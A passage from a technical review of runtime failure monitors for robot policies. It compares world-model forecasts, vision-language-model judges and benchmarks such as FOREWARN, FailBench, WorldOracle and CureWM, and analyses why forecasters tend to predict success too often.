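$$-\log p(z) = \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the squared gap divided by the model's predicted variance, so the same gap counts for less where that variance is higher. PATCH computes this score for each small region of the image from an overhead camera. It discounts changes explained by the robot's own movement and counts only regions along the path that the current action chunk will take. A change must also persist to count. The world model learns only from normal runs.

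Zhou and colleagues tested PATCH on 400 short recordings of one arm folding a towel and another placing a cup on a rack. The recordings formed four equal groups, and an alarm was correct only when a lasting obstacle was in the robot's path.

| What happened | Share of recordings with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5% |
| Clutter away from the path | 4% |
| Hand or towel briefly in the path | 7% |
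| Lasting obstacle in the path | 97% |

Balanced accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the best competing method. A simple measure of change in the latents raised an alarm for 97% of brief obstructions. Counting only the robot's path reduced this to 91%, and adding action-conditioned prediction cut it to 31%. Filtering out the robot's own movement and requiring changes to persist brought it down to 7%.

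The test suits PATCH unusually well because the test's groups mirror the conditions built into the method. It covers obstacles in the path but not bad grasps. Zhou and colleagues report no lead time. An alarm can't come before the obstacle appears, and waiting to see whether the obstacle stays adds a delay, but the alarm can still come before the arm reaches the obstacle. In a live comparison with 20 trials per monitor, PATCH signalled the disturbance correctly in 18 trials and the robot completed the task in 17. The rival that did best in the recorded test signalled correctly in 16 live trials, but the robot completed the task in only six, mainly because that monitor often failed to detect that the path was clear again.

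Knowing the planned actions also helps separate expected changes from unexpected ones. In simulated household tasks, Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot or its objects and measured how often CheckVLA raised an alarm early enough for a correction to help. With a false-alarm target of 5% of successful runs, it did so for 77.9% of disturbances. The rate was 48.6% for a version without actions and 37.9% for one trained with shuffled actions, so the wrong actions gave worse results than no actions, as with ReAP.

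CheckVLA's world-model score can flag failures that the policy's own confidence misses. In runs without added disturbances, 48% of failures came from the quarter of runs in which the policy was confident but the score was high. Both signals missed another 25% of failures, which came from runs in which neither the policy's uncertainty nor the score was high.

A poor forecaster is harder to rule out as the cause of an alarm. When Xu and colleagues pooled the raw gaps from their eight tasks, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, although it was above 0.5 on every task separately. Some tasks are harder to predict, so a gap that is normal on one can be abnormal on another. The normal range therefore has to come from the same task, and for some tasks even from the same trained copy of the policy. A developer has no such range for a new task and can't tell whether a large gap means that the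 robot is failing or that the forecast is poor.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. Requiring both reduced false alarms in new but harmless scenes, and the monitor still predicted 91% of failures.

### Checking whether forecasts deserve trust

A monitor that judges the predicted future can also use the gap between forecast and outcome, which it can measure once the forecast's horizon has passed. If the last few forecasts were far off, a new one that predicts no failure deserves less trust, and the monitor can shorten its horizon, slow the robot or call a person.

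*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when a world-action model should make a new plan. The model predicts 64 actions together with latents of the expected video. While the robot carries out the plan, a small trained network uses the predicted video, the current image, the actions and the instruction to check whether the remaining actions still make sense. Each check takes 15 milliseconds.

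The researchers warn against relying on visual mismatch alone, because some mismatches don't affect the plan, and even a slight change in contact can ruin it. Their results on 50 simulated tasks, each run 100 times per setting, support the warning.

| When the robot replans | Success in standard scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| After all 64 actions, with no check | 87.5% | 87.4% |
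| When predicted and real latents differ too much | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| When the trained network rejects the remaining plan | 88.9% | 88.2% |

The simple latent check did worse than no check, so a raw gap between forecast and observation seems a poor reason to abandon a plan. The trained network did better, though only by about one percentage point. In a separate analysis of about 2,000 runs, Wang and colleagues found that the network's warnings helped predict failure. When it triggered a new plan, matching runs that continued without a check failed 78% of the time, compared with 32% when it kept the existing one.

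A developer can also use the gap between the forecast and what happened to improve the next forecast. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Feedback World Model, a system that uses each newly observed state to correct its predictor before the predictor guides the policy again.

However, a model's recent accuracy is a limited guide to its next forecast, because ten accurate forecasts while the arm crosses an empty table are little evidence that it will predict a grasp well. A developer could record accuracy separately for each phase of the task, so that the monitor weights a grasp forecast by the accuracy of earlier grasp forecasts.

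## Experiments with vision-language models as judges of imagined outcomes

A small classifier needs newly labelled runs whenever a user adds a requirement, such as keeping the gripper away from a cup's oily handle. A VLM can take the requirement as a sentence, but it still needs a prediction of what will happen if the robot follows its plan.

### Why the VLM doesn't make the forecast

A vision-language model (VLM) can recognise that a knife near a hand is dangerous, but it struggles to predict from raw motor commands where the knife will end up. Developers therefore use a world model to predict the outcome and the VLM only to judge it.

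Wu and colleagues tested this division in *From Foresight to Forethought* with their system, FOREWARN. They fine-tuned two versions of the same VLM on the same written descriptions of robot runs. One received the current images and the planned commands as text, so it had to work out the outcome itself. The other received a world model's forecast. Descriptions from the version without a forecast matched what the robot did 37% of the time, compared with 82% for the version with one.

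VLMs can still give some warning without a world model. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, 2026) tested three families of VLMs on video and motion data from three robotic case studies. Farooq concluded that they can support early safety monitoring, but that the best setup depends on whether the developer most wants accurate verdicts, reliable confidence or timely warnings. Failures may be easier to predict in navigation, the study's setting, than in grasping, because a video can show a robot driving towards a person before any collision.

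### Frames, latents or text

The simplest way to give a VLM a forecast is to show it the predicted frames. In the FOREWARN study, GPT-4o described the outcome correctly for 35% of runs when it saw 16 predicted frames, and for 52% when it saw frames of what really happened. Even with a perfect forecast, then, it would be wrong about half the time, often about where the gripper touched the object. These results don't prove that frames are a poor format, because GPT-4o had no training on these tasks and the world model worked with images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

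A developer can also skip turning the world model's latents into pictures. A VLM converts every picture into lists of numbers before processing it, so a small trained layer can convert the latents into the same form. This saves time, but the developer has to train a new layer for each world model. A third option is to have a model write the forecast as text and a language model or a fixed rule evaluate it.

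### How FOREWARN chooses a plan

FOREWARN converts latents into text and then judges the text. It first samples 100 plans from the policy and, because many are nearly identical, reduces them to six. The paper's main text and appendix describe this reduction differently. In the main text, the system keeps a plan and discards others close to it. In the appendix, it sorts the plans into six clusters by the gripper's path and averages each cluster. An average can be a plan the policy would never have produced, so the difference could affect the results.

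The world model, DreamerV3, encodes the current images and predicts a latent for each of the next 64 steps, or about four seconds. FOREWARN passes every fourth latent to the VLM. Wu and colleagues trained the world model on 300 runs per task, including demonstrations and the policy's successful and failed attempts. For each plan, it predicts only the most likely future, so it can miss a less likely failure.

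The VLM is Llama 3.2 with its image encoder replaced by the world model, which connects to it through a single linear layer. For training, people described what the robot actually did, such as grasping the cup by its handle, and the VLM learned to produce these descriptions from the predicted latents. Because it trained on flawed forecasts paired with true outcomes, it could learn to correct some of the world model's regular mistakes. Fine-tuning changed only about 0.27% of the parameters.

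In the last step, the VLM receives its own six descriptions and the user's request, and picks the best plan. The researchers tested the system on a real arm that had to grasp a cup, pick up a bag of chips, or put a fork in a bowl. They then changed the request. For example, the user first asked the robot to serve a cup of water to a guest, which made the handle the right place to grip, and then warned that the handle was covered in oil. Each table cell gives the success rate for the original request, then for the changed one.

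| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 50% | 20% / 40% | 10% / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 60% |
| Small classifier that reads the forecast | 80% / 0% | 70% / 10% | 70% / 20% |
| VLM that reads the forecast but writes no description | 80% / 30% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| VLM without a forecast | 40% / 30% | 20% / 50% | 20% / 20% |

With the original requests, the small classifier, trained on a few hundred labelled runs, did as well as FOREWARN. FOREWARN did better when the request changed, because the classifier never receives the request and kept choosing grasps that had been right before. The VLM that did not first describe the outcome also did badly, which suggests that the description helped the model apply its general knowledge.

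The paper reports 20 trials for each result, but its error margins are consistent with only ten, so a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to only one or two trials. Most of FOREWARN's leads after a change of request are much larger.

A decision takes 3.7 seconds. The world model takes only 0.1 seconds of that, writing the descriptions takes 1.3, and choosing among them takes 2.3. The robot has to wait for the answer before it moves, because if it started right away, a four-second plan would be almost finished when the answer arrived.

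### Choosing a plan and vetoing one

Like a planner, FOREWARN only has to rank its options, so errors that affect all six forecasts equally don't change its choice. It also picks a plan when all six are bad, because it assumes the policy has proposed at least one good one. A monitor checking a single plan instead has to determine whether that plan is good enough.

Wu and colleagues also tested this case, on 20 runs each for the cup and the bag. With the original requests, FOREWARN approved 76% of the good plans and stopped 89% of the bad ones. With the changed requests, it approved 73% and stopped 78%. The small classifier approved 76% and stopped 93% with the original requests, but approved only 12% and stopped only 30% with the changed ones.

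Vetoing a plan can prevent a failure but doesn't complete the task. Suppose 30 of 100 plans would succeed, which is the cup policy's success rate by itself. With the original-request figures, the monitor would reduce failures from 70 to about eight, but it would also reduce completed tasks from 30 to about 23. If each run had five such checks with independent errors, false alarms would interrupt about 75% of good runs.

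To complete more tasks, the robot needs an alternative when the monitor vetoes a plan. If it kept sampling plans until the monitor approved one, about 75% of the plans it executed would succeed, close to what FOREWARN achieved by choosing among plans. If only 5% of the policy's plans were good, the same monitor would raise success to just 27%.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of repeated veto in a system called SEAL. The policy first writes a short text plan, such as picking up the soup, and then samples ten action sequences to carry it out. Copies of a simulator play out the sequences. GPT-4o compares the initial image with the final ones and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the sequence achieved the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

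The robot is tested in the same simulator that makes the forecast. Once the VLM judge approves, the system continues from the simulated end state, so the forecast is always right. The results therefore show what the judge can add when prediction is perfect. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either could be wrong.

With the largest training set, SEAL raised success on the LIBERO-10 tasks from 89% to 97%. Success rose from 25% to 45% in scenes with a different background and camera angle, and from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar skills. A judge can't help much if the policy rarely proposes a good sequence. With the smallest training set, the policy completed 18% of new combinations by itself and 16% with SEAL.

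GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, and it did worse when objects were partly hidden. Each query took 7 to 10 seconds. GPT-4o also received only the start and end of a sequence, so it would miss any hazard in between.

### Predicting consequences in words

FOREWARN spends most of its running time on language, but it also needs a separate world model to make its forecast. DILLO, the system in *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use one. It takes the policy's latent for the current scene and the planned action chunk, and directly writes a sentence describing the outcome and a positive or negative verdict. A negative verdict means the chunk would make the robot stall, move erratically or head towards failure.

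A larger VLM produces DILLO's training text. Its input includes images of what happened in simulation, the exact positions of the gripper and objects, and whether the chunk led to success. DILLO then learns to produce the same descriptions and verdicts without images. The training runs come from policies with success rates of about 20%, 50% and 80%, so they include near misses as well as obvious failures. The researchers also added noise to the policies' observations to cause more mistakes.

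At each decision, DILLO checks five chunks at once, and the robot executes one with a positive verdict. If all five verdicts are negative, the robot executes one of the chunks anyway. This keeps the robot moving, but DILLO would need changes to serve as a safety stop. The one-billion-parameter version adds 0.26 seconds per decision and the four-billion-parameter version adds 0.38, compared with 3.7 for FOREWARN.

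In simulation, the larger version raised success on three MetaWorld tasks from 65% to 80%, 80% to 85%, and 75% to 90%. Each task had 20 runs, so the largest gains amount to three more successful runs. On four LIBERO task sets, success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, it fell from 71.4% to 70.5%.

In a further analysis of 900 LIBERO-90 runs, a moderate rejection threshold raised success by 1.7% overall and by 17.5% on tasks where the policy usually did badly. A stricter threshold lowered overall success by 4.4%. Pappa and colleagues conclude that a system for many tasks needs a separate threshold for each kind of task.

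DILLO's reported verdict accuracy of 91.4% matches the larger version's average on the three MetaWorld tasks. That version averages about 87% on the five LIBERO sets. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show what share of bad chunks DILLO catches.

Pappa and colleagues argue that visual forecasts are unnecessary for preventing failures because the policy's latent and planned actions contain enough information. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a trained predictor can be useful without visual forecasts. The study compares DILLO's descriptions with those of VLMs that had no task-specific training, but not with those of a visual world model trained on the same runs. A VLM of the same size that saw the real future image described the movements more accurately than DILLO in seven of eight settings, though it had the easier task of describing what had already happened.

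The policy's latent may also leave out dangers that the camera images show. Training a policy to open drawers does little to make it represent a person's hand beside the drawer. If the policy's encoder leaves out the hand, DILLO can't warn about it, however well DILLO has learned from the latent. A separate world model could also leave out dangers, but it wouldn't necessarily leave out the same ones as the policy's encoder.

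In an earlier system, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, used a language model to predict outcomes and a fixed rule to judge them, with no training on the robot. The image model Segment Anything finds the objects in each frame. The system writes the coordinates of their centres and the past actions into a prompt, and GPT-3.5 or Gemma predicts the next coordinates. The rule then checks, for example, whether a balanced pole leans by less than 45 degrees.

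The researchers tested the system on two simple simulations, the cart pole and a lunar lander. With four past frames and the pole starting upright, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.99 at ten steps and 0.96 at 30. These scores are high because most cases were safe, but GPT-3.5 wrongly classified 35% of unsafe cases as safe at ten steps and 82% at 30. For a small network trained on 30,000 sequences, these error rates were 8% and 19%.

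On the lander, GPT-3.5 classified almost no unsafe cases as safe, but its F1 score fell from 0.95 at 10 steps to 0.59 at 60 steps because it rejected many safe cases. The trained network that did well on the cart had an F1 score of 0 on the lander. Readable coordinates let a developer see which object the forecast got wrong, but a language model that predicts them can still be an unreliable simulator.

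### How well VLMs judge robot videos

A recording of the real outcome is equivalent to a perfect forecast, so testing judges on recordings shows how many errors come from the judges themselves. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and tested whether 13 VLM-based judges could classify each as a success or failure. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depended on contact, none exceeded 0.60.

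When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to report success. More reasoning didn't correct this, and wrong answers tended to have longer explanations. Five judges fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they were built on or compared with, apart from the smallest. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two percentage points without retraining. A monitor could similarly crop the video around the fingertips, if the area that matters were known in advance.

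Generated video is also harder to judge because objects may appear from nowhere or pass through one another. In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs whether each of 468 generated clips showed the robot completing its task, and compared their answers with human labels. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right for 74.4% of clips and had an F1 score of 69.5% for recognising completed tasks.

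Qwen3-VL and a version of InternVL3.5 reported success too often, while Qwen2.5-VL reported failure too often. Combining the judges didn't cancel these biases. In an extreme case, if one of three judges approves nearly every clip and another rejects nearly every clip, the third decides almost every majority vote. Combining judges can offset a general bias towards one answer, but it can't add evidence that all of them missed.

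Khose and colleagues also track individual objects and flag any that vanish, appear or jump. This gives a more specific diagnosis than a yes-or-no verdict. However, the method compares the generated video with a recording of the real run, so a monitor can't use it before the robot moves.

*RoboGaze* (2026) describes a way to check generated clips without such a recording. Its benchmark has 914 clips from five video generators, with human notes on what went wrong, when and how badly. When the researchers asked eight VLMs to reason step by step and list the failures, the models reported failures in 83% of the failure-free clips, on average.

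This is the opposite of the bias towards success in *FailBench*, and one likely reason is that the questions differ. A VLM that has to list failures may report one in an ordinary movement, whereas a VLM asked a yes-or-no question about success can answer yes when the clip is unclear. A developer therefore has to test the exact prompt that the monitor will use.

The RoboGaze system first lists the steps of the task and the objects in the scene, then cuts the video into four-second windows and groups them by step. For each step, it runs up to three of six specialist prompts, which cover matters such as task progress, object consistency and physical plausibility. A final critic prompt checks each reported failure against the video and can reject it. With RoboGaze, the eight VLMs correctly reported no failures in 85% of failure-free clips on average.

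The critic accounts for most of this improvement. Without the critic, the version based on Gemma4-31B raised many more false alarms, clearing only 21% of failure-free clips instead of 86%. It also found slightly more of the severe failures, 94% instead of 91%.

For a robot monitor, whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is. If the same percentages applied to checks of robot plans, the critic would prevent 65 false alarms per 100 safe plans but miss three more hazards per 100 dangerous ones. If half of all plans were dangerous, the critic would be worthwhile unless a miss was more than about 22 times as bad as a needless stop. If one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 22,000 times.

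Some of the failures that RoboGaze reports are faults in the video, not in the robot's plan. If a predicted hand passes through a cup, the forecast is unreliable, but the real robot may still grasp the cup correctly. A monitor needs a separate response for this case, such as making a new forecast or slowing down. A report with no failures doesn't prove that the plan is safe, because RoboGaze's list of failures excludes safety and the feasibility of actions, and a video with no visible fault can show a grasp that won't happen.

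### How the two kinds of error combine

A monitor can miss a failure because the forecast is wrong or because the judge misreads the forecast. Suppose that, for 100 plans that will fail, the forecast shows the failure in 80 and a false success in 20. Suppose also that the judge raises an alarm for 90% of forecasts that show failure and 10% of those that show success.

| Forecast for a plan that will fail | Judge raises an alarm | Judge approves |
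|---|---|---|
| Shows the failure (80 plans) | 72 | 8 |
| Shows a false success (20 plans) | 2 | 18 |

The monitor catches 74 failures and misses 26. In 18 of the misses, the forecast wrongly shows success and the judge reads it correctly, so a judge that made no reading errors would still approve those plans. Two of the catches are luck, because the forecast wrongly shows success but the judge misreads it as a failure.

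If the forecast wrongly shows failure for ten of 100 plans that will succeed, the judge raises an alarm for nine of those ten and for nine of the other 90, which makes 18 false alarms. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the mean of 74% and 82%, or 78%, which is lower than the forecaster's 85% and the judge's 90%.

This follows from a general rule. Let $f$ be the share of failing plans for which the forecast shows failure, and $g$ the share of good plans for which it does. Let $c$ and $a$ be the judge's alarm rates for forecasts that show failure and success. If the judge's errors don't depend on whether the forecast is true, then

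$$\text{failures caught} - \text{false alarms} = (f - g)(c - a).$$

In the example, this is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, which matches 74% minus 18%. With a judge as accurate as the best one in *FailBench*, the second factor would be 0.54 and the monitor's balanced accuracy would be about 69%. With a judge whose accuracy is 0.60, the best level on contact-heavy assembly, the monitor's balanced accuracy would be 57%. If the forecaster shows success equally often for good and bad plans, the first factor is zero and the monitor does no better than chance with any judge.

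Real errors may not be independent. A grasp with hidden fingertips is hard to predict and hard to judge, so the forecast and the judge may both be wrong on the same plans. The judge may also reject some false successes because they look physically impossible. If it rejected ten of the 20 in the example instead of two, the monitor would catch 82 failures, more than the 80 that the forecasts show.

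FOREWARN was more accurate on both tasks than the product of its stages' accuracies would suggest. On the cup task, its world model was right in 80% of cases, its descriptions in 90% and its final reasoning in 100%. The product is 72%, but the complete monitor was right in 90% of cases. On the bag task, the product is 45% and the measured accuracy was 75%. Some mistakes, such as misplacing the exact point of contact, don't change the verdict, and training on flawed forecasts may have taught the VLM to allow for others.

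Developers can measure how much error comes from the forecast and how much from the judge by testing the same judge on the forecast and on a recording of the real outcome. In the FOREWARN study, replacing forecasts with real outcomes raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned VLM's descriptions only from 82% to 85%, a much smaller gain than GPT-4o's. Better forecasts would therefore have improved the fine-tuned VLM's descriptions little on these tasks.

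## Comparisons of imagined outcomes with what robots really did

A wrong forecast can mislead even a perfect judge, so researchers also test forecasts separately. They give the world model the first image from a recording of a robot and the commands the robot carried out. The model predicts the rest of the video, which they compare with the recording. Both start from the same scene and follow the same commands, so any difference in outcome comes from the model's error or from chance.

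Failed attempts are the most important test of a monitor. If the real gripper missed the cup but the forecast shows it lifting the cup, a monitor that relies on the forecast would miss the failure. Average accuracy can hide such errors, so a useful test reports separately how often the forecast shows failure for attempts that failed and for attempts that succeeded.

### Two-minute forecasts in WorldOracle

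Duan and colleagues used this design in WorldOracle, a benchmark from October 2026 with 335 recorded episodes. The four tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People controlled robots remotely in 175 episodes and used their own hands in 100, and the $\pi_{0.5}$ policy controlled a robot in the other 60. A human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts. About 40% of these attempts fail, for example through an empty grasp, a drop or a spill.

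The researchers score each forecast from 0 to 100 on up to four measures. To score the physical outcome, GPT-5.5 describes the real scene at the end of each attempt in short statements, such as "The banana is on the table", and checks them against the predicted image. The position score measures how closely the predicted arm and objects follow their recorded paths. The appearance score compares the predicted and real image regions around the arm and objects. For models that predict several camera views, a fourth score measures whether the arm is in the right place in every view.

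Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the two-armed AgiBot G2. The table gives scores for the first 30 seconds and for the full episode.

| World model | Physical outcome | Position of arm and objects |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 / 60.3 | 81.4 / 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 / 42.1 | 54.0 / 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 / 33.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 |
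| Ctrl-World | 51.2 / 38.3 | 57.1 / 29.4 |

All the models predicted the arm's position better than the object's. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. A likely reason is that the commands almost completely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on contact. In one forecast, the arm closely followed its recorded path, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open. An accurate forecast of the arm is therefore little reason to trust the forecast of the object.

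The steep decline over time would be less of a problem for a monitor, which would start each forecast from a new camera image. These models receive no real image after the start, so an early mistake affects every later attempt. If the forecast puts an apple in the basket when the real gripper dropped it, later statements about the apple will also be wrong.

The main results combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model predicted success for an attempt that failed. The physical-outcome score is a poor substitute because many of its statements concern objects that the robot didn't touch. After an empty grasp, a model gets full marks for leaving every fruit where it was. The VLM judge also makes mistakes. In 40 cases, the researchers replaced the final image with one from the end of the previous attempt that contradicted the statement. A perfect judge would have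 reduced the score to zero, but it fell by 68% on average.

The episodes controlled by a policy are closest to what a monitor would face, because they include the policy's hesitations and corrections. IRASim had the best physical-outcome score on them, 62, followed by GE-Sim 2.0 with 57, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Even the best models therefore made many errors about outcomes in episodes that lasted only 23 seconds on average.

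### Forecasts that barely respond to the commands

In *World Models Dream of Success*, also from October 2026, Xu and colleagues tested failed attempts directly. They examined four released models. Three are versions of Cosmos Policy, a world-action model that also outputs a success score, and the fourth is Ctrl-World, which predicts video. The researchers took commands that complete a task, $a^+$, and altered them into commands that fail, $a^-$. Over $N$ such pairs, each with the same starting situation $x$, they measured the average difference in the success score $V$:

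$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A model that ignores the commands has a gap of zero between the average scores of successful and failing commands. The version of Cosmos Policy for the simulated LIBERO tasks gave successful commands an average score of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601. With a version for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the researchers froze the commands, reversed their order or opened both grippers, and the score changed by less than 0.01. They didn't execute these altered commands, so the test shows whether the model responds to a change but not whether it predicts the outcome correctly.

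Ctrl-World has no success score, so Xu and colleagues compared its final predicted image with recordings of a successful and a failed attempt. They used a real Franka arm moving a cup, and first adapted the model to the scene with successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 failed attempts, the predicted image's latent representation was closer to the successful recording than to the failed one.

### How CureWM repairs a released model

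CureWM is a method of further training a model on altered demonstrations. It divides a successful demonstration into phases such as approach, grasp and carry. It then changes the commands from a chosen moment on, so each failure begins exactly like a success. The six alterations include a weaker grip, an early release and a tilted wrist, each at several strengths. The robot or simulator executes the altered commands, and the system records the results. Training continues on the original data plus these recordings, with no change to the model's architecture or training objective.

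Executing the commands is essential because many altered demonstrations still succeed. In the main LIBERO test set, 1,196 of 1,680 (71%) succeeded. Labelling every altered demonstration as a failure would have taught the model that many workable grasps fail.

For LIBERO, CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from the LIBERO-Goal task set. The table compares the repaired model with one that received the same amount of further training on the official data. Each cell gives the result without CureWM, then with it.

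| Task set | Failures scored as successes | Successes scored as failures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% / 30% | 31% / 38% | 0.495 / 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% / 48% | 36% / 35% | 0.522 / 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% / 37% | 57% / 59% | 0.466 / 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% / 2.5% | 99% / 99% | 0.483 / 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, balanced accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, but the monitor would interrupt 38% of good attempts, which would make it hard to use. The gain was smaller on two task sets that contributed no altered demonstrations, and there was no gain on LIBERO-10.

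The improvement also depended on the type of mistake. The AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed near 0.5 when the gripper shook during contact. For approaches that overshot the object, it was already 0.88 before the repair, so the released model could already detect some mistakes. For a tilted wrist, the AUC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successes scored as failures also rose, from 35% to 68%.

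CureWM improved the success scores more than the predicted images. Among 231 of the failures, the share with a high success score fell from 73% to 28%, while the share whose predicted image looked more like a success fell only from 56% to 45%. A monitor that shows these images to a VLM would therefore gain less from CureWM than one that uses the score.

On the real arm, the researchers trained Ctrl-World on ordinary successes plus 90 failed and 24 successful altered attempts. In two evaluations with 30 failed attempts, 10 of this model's forecasts were closer to a success, compared with 27 for a model that received further training on ordinary successes alone. When the researchers added only the 24 successful altered attempts to the second model's training, all 15 of its forecasts in the first evaluation were closer to a success, so the failures seem to have been necessary.

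Three people outside the project also judged the videos from the first evaluation, without seeing the recordings. The table shows their majority verdicts for the model before and after repair.

| What the real attempt did | Forecast looked successful before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Succeeded | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Before the repair, the forecast showed failure for 47% of failed attempts and 40% of successful ones, so it contained almost no information about the outcome. If the judge were as accurate as the best in *FailBench*, and its errors were independent of the forecast's, a monitor using these forecasts would have a balanced accuracy of about 52%. After the repair, it would reach 77%, the judge's own accuracy. These are the most encouraging results for video forecasts, but they come from only 20 attempts with one robot and one cup.

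### Lower optimism is not enough

Xu and colleagues use "optimism" for the share of failures that a model scores as successes. They warn that lower optimism does not necessarily mean a better model, because a model can reduce it by giving every attempt a lower score. On LIBERO-10, a model gave high success scores to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low scores to 99% of successes, so its balanced accuracy was 49%.

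The researchers produced the same effect deliberately by labelling every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, optimism fell to 10%, against 17% for properly trained CureWM. But the average score for successful commands fell to 0.147. On new attempts, the gap between successful and failing commands was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

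Better predictions also don't guarantee better robot control. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to choose actions and predict their outcomes. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, training on altered grasps reduced its success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 runs to 17. Adding altered drawer and door attempts to the training brought successes back up to 25 and raised the AUC for detecting failures to 0.839, compared with 0.634 for the released model. The researchers measured that AUC three-quarters of the way through each run, so it doesn't show that early detection improved. A developer could leave the policy unchanged by training a separate copy of the network and using that copy only for monitoring.

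### Why models predict success

The usual explanation is that robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. According to *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), this creates a strong expectation of success, based on the opening scene, that outweighs the evidence in the commands.

Xu and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why training may not correct this. Suppose each situation $x$ in the data appears with only one action, $a = \pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$ that uses the action, there is another that ignores it,

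$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and makes exactly the same predictions on the training data. The data can't favour one over the other. A network may still learn to use actions from related situations, but nothing in its training error forces it to.

If this explanation is right, more training on successes shouldn't help and may do harm. Yang and colleagues compared versions of the DreamDojo model before and after further training on successful demonstrations. The two-billion-parameter version's task completion under good commands rose from 14% to 92%, but its score for preserving failures under bad commands fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8 on preserving failures both before and after, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem either.

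This evidence has two weaknesses. The smaller model rarely showed a completed task even when given good commands, so some of the failures it showed may have occurred because it couldn't generate a success. Yang and colleagues also assumed that their altered commands would fail and didn't execute them. When Xu and colleagues altered LIBERO demonstrations in the same ways, most still succeeded. Some of the forecasts that *MiraBench* counts as too optimistic may therefore be correct.

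A shortage of failures in the training data can't be the whole cause of this optimism. The official LIBERO data for Cosmos Policy included 300 failed runs among 2,000 recordings, and when Xu and colleagues repeated those failures more often in training, optimism stayed at 78%. About 20% of the AgiBot training data in WorldOracle are failed or poor attempts, yet models trained on that data still made many errors about outcomes.

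The kind of failure seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from the policy's own runs and another on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed, with the same number from each task. The gap between successful and failing commands was 0.014 with the first model and 0.124 with the second. This fits the mathematical argument, because an altered demonstration shows two actions in the same situation with different outcomes. However, the test attempts were also altered demonstrations, which favoured the model trained on them. The comparison therefore doesn't test which training data are better for predicting the policy's own failures, as a monitor must.

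### Success rates estimated inside a world model

Researchers also use world models to estimate how often a policy will succeed, which saves time on real robots. The policy acts on predicted images, and a vision-language model judges the result. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared such estimates with results from the LIBERO simulator. They tested OpenVLA both as released and with random noise added to its commands.

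| Policy and tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the success rate of the familiar policy, whose runs were part of the model's training data, and overestimated the success rates of the noisy policies. The overestimate was largest for slight noise, at 41 percentage points, possibly because slight noise keeps the arm close to a successful path, where a model can most easily generate the usual ending. Part of the error may also come from GPT-4o, which judged the videos. It rarely mistook failures for successes in recordings, but Khose and colleagues found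 that VLMs are unreliable judges of generated video.

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, which is true within each half of the table but not across the two. In the simulator, the original policy had an average success rate of 67% and the slightly noisy one 9%. The world model gave them 42% and 50%, a difference within the margin of error, so its estimates did not show the large loss of skill.

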